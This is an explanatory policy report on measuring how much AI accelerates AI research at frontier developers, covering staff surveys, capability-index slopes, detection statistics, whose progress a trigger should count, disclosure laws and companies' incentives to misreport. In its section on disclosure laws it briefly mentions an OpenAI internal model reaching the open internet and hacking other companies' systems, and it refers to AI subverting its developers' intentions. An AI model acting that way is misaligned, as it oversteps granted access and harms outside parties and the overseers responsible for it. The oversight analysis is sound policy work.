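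With β at 0.5, an uplift of only 1.5x would mean that useful code had risen 2.25-fold and that one line of the old code was worth about 3.6 lines of the new. That is possible, but a lot of the new code would have to be waste. The model could also underestimate uplift, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made other work 1.3 times as productive, uplift would rise from 2.83x to 3.2x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the model.

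### What transcripts add

Transcripts show what people used AI for, which a count of lines of code can't. METR studied transcripts from seven of its own staff from January 2026. An AI model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce the successful parts by hand. METR compared these estimates with the time staff spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person.

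METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift. The AI model's time estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of people's own, but were more often too long than too short. Staff also used AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a small sample from one person, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

The figures also cover only assisted work. Someone who codes with AI for four hours at 4x and spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, a 2.5x speedup overall. The person with the 13x speedup kept more than two agents running on average, while the others mostly ran one, so people who work differently can get very different speedups from the same model.

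### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI publishes a different kind of evidence, the share of research tasks that agents finish without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites figures from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

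A completion rate is hard to turn into a speedup. If a researcher's job consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks like these, and agents finished 46% of them instantly while a person did the rest by hand, the job would go 1.85 times as fast. Checking the agents' work would lower that figure, but agents also save time on tasks where a person has to step in, which would raise it. OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement since March may come from choosing tasks better.

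Spending on agents is a better measure of how much people use them than of what they gain. The median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at list prices, and $2,400 in October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached about $23,000. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had more compute by then, which would have raised the number anyway.

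In the November report's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This is the most useful number for estimating uplift. If 40% is the most they would give up, and the alternative is no agents, six people with agents are worth ten without, an uplift of 1.7x in headcount. If output grows with the square root of headcount, the serial uplift is only 1.3x.

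Anthropic staff were informally reporting 12x at about the same time. The two companies may differ, and OpenAI's respondents may have assumed they would keep older agents, which would make the trade less attractive. But the difference in questions probably explains much of such a large gap between two leading developers. People asked to imagine losing four in ten colleagues may think harder about what AI is worth to them than people asked only to name a multiple.

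### Which multiples the evidence can tell apart

Greenblatt's correction of 4x to 1.6x implies that staff overstated their uplift by a factor of 2.5. If the factor can be anywhere from 1 (no error) to 2.5, a true uplift of 1.5x would give survey readings from 1.5x to 3.8x, a true 3x would give 3x to 7.5x, and a true 10x would give 10x to 25x. Surveys could then distinguish 3x from 10x, but a reading between 3x and 3.8x could come from a true uplift of either 1.5x or 3x. A survey could also fail to distinguish 1.5x from no gain, as it would have in 2025.

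On this reasoning, the 4x reading from March 2026 means a true uplift between 1.6x and 4x. Kwa's estimate from code has different weaknesses and falls in the middle of that range, so Anthropic's researchers had probably passed 1.5x by then. Neither source shows whether they had reached 3x. The autumn reading of 12x would mean a true uplift between 4.8x and 12x, which is above 3x and could be as high as 10x. But if people were thinking of speed and counting work of little value, as in the website example, the reading could be nearly four times too high and the true figure about 3x.

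These errors matter less for a trigger based on how fast whole models improve. If labour and compute are weighted equally and algorithms supply half of progress, an uplift of 4.8x to 12x corresponds to a capability speedup of 1.6x to 2.2x. This range is much narrower, but it still includes Anthropic's 2x threshold, and the conversion introduces its own errors.

### What a survey for a trigger should ask

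The survey question has to describe the same quantity as the trigger. For researcher uplift, Greenblatt's definition easily becomes a question for managers: if your team lost all its AI tools but could work several hours for each hour that passes, how many hours would it need to be as valuable to the company as it was last month? This wording measures value, gives no credit for unneeded work, and distinguishes faster people from more people. The comparison is always with having no AI, so the answer can't shrink merely because last year's model has become normal.

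METR recommends putting such questions to managers or to staff who study productivity, because they are closer to decisions about what AI is worth. Respondents should be able to give any number, along with the chance that the true figure is above the trigger. If the company checks unusual answers, it should check low ones as carefully as high ones. Asking the same people every few months would show whether their forecasts came true, and METR would like to do this with its own survey.

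Managers should not have to estimate how much faster whole models are improving, because nobody can see that from inside one team. METR notes that even an accurate speedup figure for each employee would leave out research that AI does on its own and changes in how the company is organised.

A company would have to take AI away from some teams to measure how much people still overestimate even with better-worded questions. METR suggests doing this at random for a month, to make people's answers about what AI is worth to them more than hypothetical. Comparing those teams' output with what their managers had predicted would give the company the correction factor that 2026 surveys lack.

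## Estimates from the pace of model improvement

Staff can't tell from their own work how fast whole models are improving, but benchmark scores measure at least part of it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is based partly on such scores. This method can detect a 3x speedup within about half a year, but it needs a year or more to detect a 1.5x speedup. A single outstanding model or a different choice of scale can also shift the estimate by 1.5x.

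### How the index turns scores into a pace

A single benchmark is useful for only a short time, because it is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index links many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *k*. The expected score is

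score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *k* is 0.2, a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and one 10 points below it should score 12%.

Models don't all have to be scored on the same benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic's version (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few of its scores overlap with Epoch's public data, so the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

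To estimate a speedup, an analyst plots the scores against time, fits one straight line before a chosen date and another after it, and divides the second slope by the first. This ratio is the capability speedup if each point represents the same proportional gain in effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues put that gain at about 7 points per tripling. At that rate, the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's example would add 14 points a year, close to the 16 points a year its models gained around 2024.

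The estimated speedup can change greatly with the date chosen for the break in the trend. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, placing the break at Claude Opus 4.5 gave slopes of 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after it, a speedup of 1.9x. Moving the break to Opus 4.6 gave slopes of 15.7 and 67.4, a speedup of 4.3x, but the second line then covered only two months. Claude Opus 4.7 later scored just one point above the trend from before Mythos Preview.

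### A rule that an auditor could apply

Anterola and colleagues simplify the method so that an outsider can use it. They measure progress with the ECI, fit a baseline slope *r*₀ to a company's scores from a fixed past period, and then compare the newest frontier model with an earlier one:

*r* = (*C*_new − *C*_old) / (*t*_new − *t*_old)

The company crosses the threshold if *r*/*r*₀ is at least 5 and the two models are at least three months apart. A frontier model here is one that scores higher than every model the company released before it. If the company releases frontier models more often than every three months, the auditor compares the newest with one at least three months older.

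This is why the 2.7x figure for Mythos Preview uses Opus 4.5 as the comparison instead of Opus 4.6, which came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview. Using Opus 4.6 would give 3.3x, which is still below the threshold.

The rule needs few data points because 5x is a high multiple. At Anthropic's baseline of about 16 points a year, scores would normally rise 4 points in three months, and the rule requires a rise of 20. If each score is typically off by 2 or 3 points, the difference between two scores is off by about 3 or 4, so measurement error could hardly account for the extra 16 points. A 2x rule would require a rise of only 8 points in three months, and error could easily account for the extra 4.

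Small errors in the baseline can also change the estimate. Anterola and colleagues took their scores from a chart and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 138, but a summary of Kaplan's December data in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives 140. Using 140 would lower the Mythos Preview result from 2.7x to 2.4x.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had far more data than an outside auditor would. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The benchmark data included unreleased models, but METR did not ask for or receive the chance to try those models itself.

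METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic did supply free AI use for the work. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

| What METR estimated | Result |
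|---|---|
| AECI slope since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same, across other choices in the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| The same, with all developers' models | 1.4x |
| Overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2x, with 1.3x or 3x unsurprising |
| AI's share of the current acceleration | Perhaps 80% |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Changing the assumed spread of task difficulty gives the wider range, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

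METR has two possible explanations for the lower 1.4x figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The figure is also relevant to deciding whose models a threshold should count.

The overall judgment of 2x draws on the index and other evidence, some of which METR could not publish. Most but not all of the team agreed with the judgment.

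The 80% figure is a guess, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) mentions a third, whose favoured explanation was a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

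METR's central estimates leave some doubt about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase is due to AI, the company would be running at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then be making it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be now. Since July, the policy has required a doubling relative to both the past pace and the current pace without AI, and the published central estimates reach 2x only on the first comparison. METR's uncertainty easily covers 2x on the second, so Cotra may still be right that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

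### What Anthropic redacted, and how METR could be wrong

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could name only the categories of this evidence, which include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers speed up.

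The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful for judging a threshold. If algorithms supply half of progress, a 2x capability speedup should come with an algorithmic speedup of about 3x, and outsiders could have used the estimates to check whether the two speedups agreed. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

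METR says the true acceleration could be higher than its estimate if automation is closer than it seems, or lower if causes other than AI explain more of it or if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in the baseline period. For example, if the company's normal pace were a fifth higher than METR's baseline, 1.9x would become 1.6x.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a more specific explanation that doesn't involve AI's help. The industry's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when it was about the same size. Anthropic could therefore have received the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning a year later.

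This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4x with all developers' models, because the baseline would already include much of OpenAI's acceleration and the later period would look less unusual. It fits METR's view that non-AI factors probably played a large role in late 2025. However, Anthropic had released a reasoning model by February 2025, about eight months before the break in its trend, so the explanation requires a long delay before the method took effect. Future models should help settle this, because a one-time gain would leave the slope steady at its new level, whereas a growing contribution from AI would keep making it steeper.

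### How many releases it takes to detect a speedup

A simple regression shows how quickly a change in slope becomes visible. If a company's models are evenly spaced in time, the standard error of the slope is

standard error = (*s*/*d*) × √(12 / (*n*³ − *n*))

Here *n* is the number of models, *d* is the time between them in years, and *s* is the typical distance of a score from the line, in points. A speedup of *m* raises a baseline slope of 16 points a year by 16 × (*m* − 1) points a year. To have an 80% chance of being detected at the 95% confidence level, this rise must be at least 2.8 times the combined standard error of the old and new slopes.

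Suppose the baseline is eight models released over 19 months, and the company then releases a model every two months. With seven recent models, an *s* of just under 3 points would give an interval about as wide as METR's, so the table uses *s* values of 2 and 3 points.

| Speedup to detect | Releases needed, *s* = 2 | Releases needed, *s* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 7 (12 months) | 10 (18 months) |
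| 2x | 4 (6 months) | 6 (10 months) |
| 3x | 3 (4 months) | 4 (6 months) |
| 2x as distinct from 1.5x | 8 (14 months) | No number is enough |

The last entry reflects uncertainty in the old slope as well as the new one. When *s* is 3, an eight-model baseline is so imprecise that even perfect knowledge of the new slope would not reliably separate 2x from 1.5x. A company that wants to use a 2x threshold therefore needs a long, carefully measured baseline as much as it needs new releases.

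The table's figures for the smallest samples are also optimistic, because they assume that the analyst already knows *s* and the date of the break. Nobody can estimate either well from three or four models. Some data points also add little information. dprkay notices that two of the internal models on METR's chart share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, and suspects that each pair is two versions of the same model. Counting such pairs as independent releases would make the slope look more certain than it is.

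### A jump that looks like a faster pace

Mythos Preview scored about 6 points more than the old trend would have predicted from Opus 4.6's score. Suppose a company releases seven models over a year, and their scores rise at the usual 16 points a year, plus one extra 6-point jump between the third and fourth models. A straight line fitted to the seven scores would have a slope of nearly 24 points a year, so an analyst would report a speedup of about 1.5x. After a second year without another jump, a line fitted to both years' scores would give a speedup of only about 1.2x.

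Todd suspected an unusually large increase in training compute partly because Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times larger. Anthropic had also been behind on the index and may simply have caught up.

METR's data are hard to explain by a jump alone. Mowshowitz says the public models on their own allow that explanation, but the internal models rule it out. A jump could still account for part of the increase. When dprkay refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the faster pace began ten weeks later. These fits depend on a few noisy scores and on which models dprkay included. They suggest that the lasting speedup for much of 2026 was nearer 1.5x than 2x, although dprkay thinks the pace has since reached about 2x.

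### Units, saturated tests and release dates

The index's zero point and the size of its points are arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale. Neither affects a speedup estimate, because shifting or rescaling every score leaves the ratio of two slopes unchanged. An uneven scale would distort the ratio, though. If each point gained since October 2025 represented 20% less real progress than an earlier point, METR's 1.9x would shrink to about 1.5x.

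METR's range of 1.1x to 2.9x reflects this kind of error. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the ECI slope changes little with the choice of benchmarks, but the slope could still be wrong if the benchmarks share an uneven scale.

METR also says Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. With *k* at 0.2, a model 20 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 98%, and one 30 points above should score 99.8%. The analyst would have to detect that 10-point gain, more than half a year's normal progress, from fewer than 2% of the questions, and some of those may have faulty answer keys. Harder benchmarks fix this for a while, but dprkay suggests that the index may be biased towards straight lines and hide a real acceleration, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

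Newer models' scores may also depend more on the software around them and on how much compute they get for each answer. If an evaluator gives them inadequate software or too little compute, the index will understate their progress.

Release dates cause a further error, because a company uses its models internally before the public sees them. This delay affects the slope only if it changes. If it shrank from four months to one over a year, the year's releases would reflect fifteen months of research, and a steady pace would look like a 1.25x speedup. METR avoided this by dating models from when most Anthropic employees could use them. Anterola and colleagues would also prefer internal dates, and note that a company could otherwise delay a release to avoid crossing the threshold.

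Public releases can lag considerably behind internal models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, so a slope estimated from public releases alone would have missed the latest gain.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, offers a partial check on the index. It is measured in hours of skilled human work, which are easier to interpret than index points. For most of the series' history, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on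 new, harder tasks. Dividing seven by 3.6 gives a speedup of 1.9x.

That agrees with METR's figure for Anthropic, but the timing is different. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, already put the horizon's growth at about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. Growing 10-fold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so the growth rate barely changed between early 2026 and November. The analysis predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending, but it had not slowed by November.

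Time horizons therefore support a doubling in the pace of improvement since before 2024 but show no clear further acceleration during 2026. This fits nostalgebraist's account of the industry as a whole. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because the series covers public models from many developers and METR had to replace tasks that were too easy for newer models. In May, Anterola and colleagues rejected time horizons for their own rule because the series was close to saturation.

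Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that neither measure matches real research. He converts ECI scores into time horizons at an 80% success rate and finds that these horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

A constant gap would not affect a speedup estimate, since multiplying every horizon by 33 does not change the doubling time. But Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If so, models are improving faster on benchmarks than at real research tasks. METR limits its finding to well-specified tasks for a similar reason, and says the link to broader real-world capability is uncertain.

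### Training speed and pretraining loss

Other public series measure something closer to algorithmic speedup. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips of the same type. Because the hardware stays the same, faster times come from better methods. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes in January 2025, a 15-fold improvement in eight months. It fell far more slowly for the rest of 2025. A baseline from those first eight months would have made almost any later pace look like a slowdown, even if AI had helped a lot. Methods that work on a small model may also fail on a large one.

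Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as a partial basis for limits. Unlike a benchmark, it can't saturate. In December 2026, Kaplan responded to OpenAI's loss curve by publishing Anthropic's, alongside Anthropic's AECI trend. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

The data in oaoage show that this measure can miss large differences in AECI score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher, about a year of progress at Anthropic's old pace. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

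Kaplan adds that companies can shift the loss by changing how they set up training or format the test text. A limit on loss might also push them towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. He would combine a loss limit with measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Plotting loss beside the index can still help analysts find the source of a speedup. If the capability slope steepens while the loss curve stays on trend, the improvement probably came from reinforcement learning. If both steepen, the first stage of training has improved as well. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's November model had a much lower loss and a higher capability score, so reinforcement learning is unlikely to explain all of its gain.

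## Counting one developer or the whole frontier

METR's estimate of 1.9x for Anthropic's models puts the company close to a 2x threshold, while its estimate of 1.4x for all developers' models puts the industry well short of it. A trigger therefore has to specify whose progress it counts. The main options are:

- each developer's pace compared with its own past
- the fastest developer's pace compared with the fastest that any developer managed in the baseline period
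- the pace at which the best model from anyone improves
- the average pace of all developers, weighted by their computing power

Anthropic's 2025 policy tracked the world's most capable model. The current policy refers to "AI aggregate capabilities", which could mean Anthropic's own models or everyone's. Cotra judged the threshold by Anthropic's own models.

### An example with three companies

Suppose three companies' models each used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index. Company A now gains 30, company B gains 13 and company C still gains 10, so their speedups are 3x, 1.3x and 1x. B has the best model, 10 points ahead of A's. A has 20% of the computing power, B has 50% and C has 30%.

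| What the trigger counts | Speedup today | Does it pass 2x? |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer against its own past | 3x, 1.3x and 1x | Yes, for A alone |
| The fastest developer | 3x | Yes, for the whole industry |
| The best model from anyone | 1.3x | Not until A takes the lead, in about seven months |
| Average weighted by computing power | 1.55x | Not until A has about 45% of the computing power |

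The delay for the best model could be longer in practice. An analyst who averaged its progress from today would not get 2x until a year had passed, and by then A would have made three years' worth of normal progress.

### Cases that cause false or missed alarms

A company that is behind can improve quickly by copying published methods, without any help from AI. xAI's Grok models may be an example. In Epoch AI's scores, they gained 16 points in the seven months from Grok-2 to Grok 4, or about 28 points a year, twice the pace of the best models from any company. xAI went from 12 points behind OpenAI's o1 to less than one point behind OpenAI's o3-pro. Over the following year, it gained only 7 points. The scores don't show how much xAI borrowed, but a strong feedback loop should have kept its progress fast after it caught up.

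A trigger could exclude a company's gains until its models overtake everyone else's. That would leave out most followers, but also company A for seven months, even if A had a real feedback loop. Investigating how a fast follower made its gains is safer.

Followers also distort the fastest-developer measure, because the fastest developer is often catching up. If xAI's 28 points a year became the baseline, a 2x threshold would be 56 points a year.

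A leading developer can appear to accelerate just because it was slow before. OpenAI's best general model gained under 3 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A year later, GPT-5 scored 21 points higher. Compared with OpenAI's own past, that is roughly a tenfold speedup, or about 3.5x if GPT-4's true score was at the low end of Epoch's 90% interval. The best score from any developer sped up much less, because other companies had kept improving during OpenAI's slow period. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in that score, starting in April 2024. Even that would nearly have set off a 2x trigger, and nostalgebraist notes that nobody credited coding agents at the time because they weren't good enough yet.

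Public scores also leave out unreleased models. If company A never released its new models, the best public model would keep improving at 1.3x. The effect has been smaller for Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, adding its internal models raised the estimated speedup only from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

A merger could switch off an alarm that compares each developer's pace with its own past pace. If A and C merged and an auditor averaged their speedups, weighted by computing power, the merged company would be at 1.8x, even if A's researchers were working exactly as before. Using the speedup of the merged company's fastest part would prevent this. Staff moves are harder to deal with, because a team takes its knowledge along. A company that hires the team may speed up because it is catching up, and a new company has no past pace to compare with. Thinking Machines, a company founded by former OpenAI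 staff, first appears in Epoch's scores in July 2026 with models at about 150 points, the same level as GPT-5.

The frontier can speed up even if no company does. Suppose the leader has always gained 6 points a year and a rival has always gained 12. When the rival takes the lead, the best model's score starts rising twice as fast.

A weighted average can rise similarly when the faster company's share grows. Todd describes this effect in AI companies' revenue, leaving out Google's Gemini. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so Anthropic's growing share raised the total growth rate. If models improved faster for this reason, a government would still have less time to prepare, but a trigger based on each company's own past would miss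 the acceleration.

### Anthropic's pace and everyone's

In Epoch's public scores, the choice determines whether progress appears to have sped up. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a speedup of 1.7x. The best score from any developer rose about 16 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 and about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, so there was no speedup.

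The results differ partly because Anthropic fell about 3 points behind the best model in the first period and caught up in the second. The 1.7x also depends on ending with Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 came out six weeks later and scored slightly lower, and ending with it gives 1.4x.

The same disagreement appeared in the policy debate before METR's assessment. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an IFP report by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), noted that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested a new, faster trend, while Epoch's showed no recent speedup as of August.

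METR's two explanations for the gap between 1.9x and 1.4x have opposite implications for a trigger. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, its own trend exaggerates its speedup, and a trigger based on that trend could go off too early. If Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers', its own trend may be the better guide to real capability, and a trigger based on everyone's scores could miss a real doubling. Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's report doesn't indicate which explanation METR thinks is more likely.

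nostalgebraist's explanation, that reasoning models sped up OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic a year later, would make both figures roughly right. Each company would have doubled its pace once, but the frontier would not have doubled twice. A 2x trigger on each company's own past would go off for both companies, and the second alarm would say little about how fast the world's best models were improving.

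### The case for counting each developer

The alarm is meant to detect a feedback loop that runs largely inside one company, because a company can use an improved model for its own research before anyone else has access to it. An industry-wide average can hide this loop, as it does for company A. Fist and colleagues also worry that a company whose research accelerates could develop internal models far ahead of public ones, and so gain a dangerous amount of power. That risk depends on the company's speed relative to the others.

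Investigators inside a company can also learn more about causes, including things that benchmark scores could not reveal. At Anthropic, for example, METR found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet contribute much to the most important parts of training, although staff saw early "signs of life".

There is also a legal reason to count a single developer. When an alarm goes off, someone has to report, add safeguards or stop training, and a law can require that of a company but not of "the frontier". But one company may then have to slow down while a competitor just below the threshold continues. Fist and colleagues want policies to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies, and a trigger that applied only to the company that crossed it could do that.

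### The case for counting the whole frontier

Governments have to prepare for the best models, whoever builds them. A hospital defending itself against AI-assisted cyberattacks has the same problem whether one company sped up its AI research threefold or several sped up theirs a little. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the frontier of automated AI development. A warning threshold based on the whole frontier fits that aim better than a separate one for each company.

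The best-model measure is also much easier to check. Anyone can recalculate the trend from Epoch's scores, whereas the public has to trust METR for much of its conclusion about Anthropic. Mergers don't affect the best-model measure, and trailing companies don't either until they reach the front. But the measure depends on companies releasing their best models, and even when they do, it is seven months late in the three-company example.

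A speedup at one company should be enough to start an investigation and impose duties on that company, while the pace of the best models is a better guide to how quickly governments need to prepare. METR (2025) similarly planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company, then combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry.

### Which developers the disclosure laws cover

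Existing rules select developers mainly by size, not by how fast they are improving. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the company and its affiliates also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows the same approach. A small company with a large speedup could fall below either limit. As algorithms become more efficient, companies can also reach a given capability with fewer operations, so models below a fixed computing limit can become more capable over time.

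The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Its safety chapter is for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

None of these rules requires a company to report a speedup multiple. Fist and colleagues point out that the safety frameworks required by California and New York cover models used only inside a company, but neither state requires disclosures specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies' systems. SB 53's whistleblower protections could apply if an employee reasonably believed that automated research created a catastrophic danger.

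Two federal bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would require reports on some internal models, including any that "has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research without being prompted. That duty would depend on what a model can do, so a regulator wouldn't need to know how fast the company's research moved in the past. The clause doesn't specify how much acceleration is "material".

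### Collecting data across companies

Fist and colleagues want frontier companies to publish how fast their models are improving, how much of the gain comes from each source, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. They also want to know how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people. Companies would share this voluntarily, partly through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Fist and colleagues would limit legal mandates to matters such as risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

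Chan and colleagues would consider making more of this reporting compulsory. They propose standardised reports to governments and outside auditors, with the strongest requirements for companies at the frontier of AI research ability or above a set level of that ability. The reports could cover the share of research contributions made by AI, gains in algorithmic efficiency, and how spending is split between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Compulsory reporting seems better for a trigger, because a company approaching the threshold has the most reason to stop volunteering data.

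Fist and colleagues think trade secrets are a manageable problem because most leading companies in the US and China already understand the general technical trends. They would share some sensitive information, such as details of new breakthroughs, only with the US government. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies could report confidentially to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. They think the most promising candidates for such reporting are the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts its developers' intentions, the division of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. Outside groups could estimate computing power and the number of researchers from public sources.

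Publishing an average for only a few companies does little to conceal each company's speedup. Suppose a government published the weighted average of 1.55x from the three-company example. If B knew each company's share of computing power, it could subtract its own contribution and calculate that A and C averaged 1.8x. If B could also tell from C's public models that C's pace hadn't changed, it could calculate that A was at 3x.

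However, knowing a company's speedup multiple would help competitors much less than knowing its methods. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it let METR publish an overall estimate but not most of the supporting evidence. A government could collect the detailed evidence in confidence and publish only how many companies had passed 2x. In the example, it would announce that one of three had done so. B might guess that it was A, but would not learn how A achieved the speedup.

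## Incentives to misreport the speedup

The people who calculate a company's speedup work for that company, which has a stake in the result whether it reports the figure to the public or only to a government. A company usually benefits from a high figure, but if its speedup is just above the threshold, it benefits from reporting a slightly lower one. Defensible choices in the analysis can move the figure either way. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on such choices.

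### Who gains from which figure

A high speedup figure helps a company raise money. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to sell shares to the public for the first time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI builds better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy compute, against $131 billion on hand. Investors who accept his reading have reason to pay more for a company whose research has already doubled in speed.

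Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic had published unaudited figures on its own acceleration, including an eightfold rise in code per engineer, days after first filing to go public. However, Anthropic warned when it published the eightfold figure that this figure overstated the productivity gain, which a company trying to exaggerate would not do.

High figures also attract researchers who want to work at the leading company, and they support calls for policy. According to Brinsa, Amodei argued in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and he called on the industry to slow down.

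A company that reports a low speedup postpones its duties under its own policy. At Anthropic, these are mainly security projects, logging and outside review. OpenAI's policy calls for a halt, so OpenAI has more to lose by reporting 5x than Anthropic has by reporting 2x. A low figure also gives regulators less reason to act and competitors less reason to hurry.

A single disclosure can serve both motives. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, observes that Anthropic's statements about acceleration in its share filing support its claim to a technical lead and also serve as a warning to investors that new safety limits could slow its products.

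### What a numerical line does

Suppose that crossing a threshold costs a company *K*, and that reporting a figure *d* below the true one costs it (*k*/2) × *d*² in legal risk and lost reputation. The square means that a large distortion costs far more than a small one. The company then gains by reporting a figure just under the threshold whenever

*d* < √(2*K*/*k*)

If *K* is 8 and *k* is 100, in arbitrary units, the limit is 0.4. A company with a true speedup anywhere from 2x to 2.4x would do better to report 1.99x. A company at 1.7x that is trying to impress investors might want to report 1.9x, so the threshold makes figures just below it attractive to companies on both sides of it.

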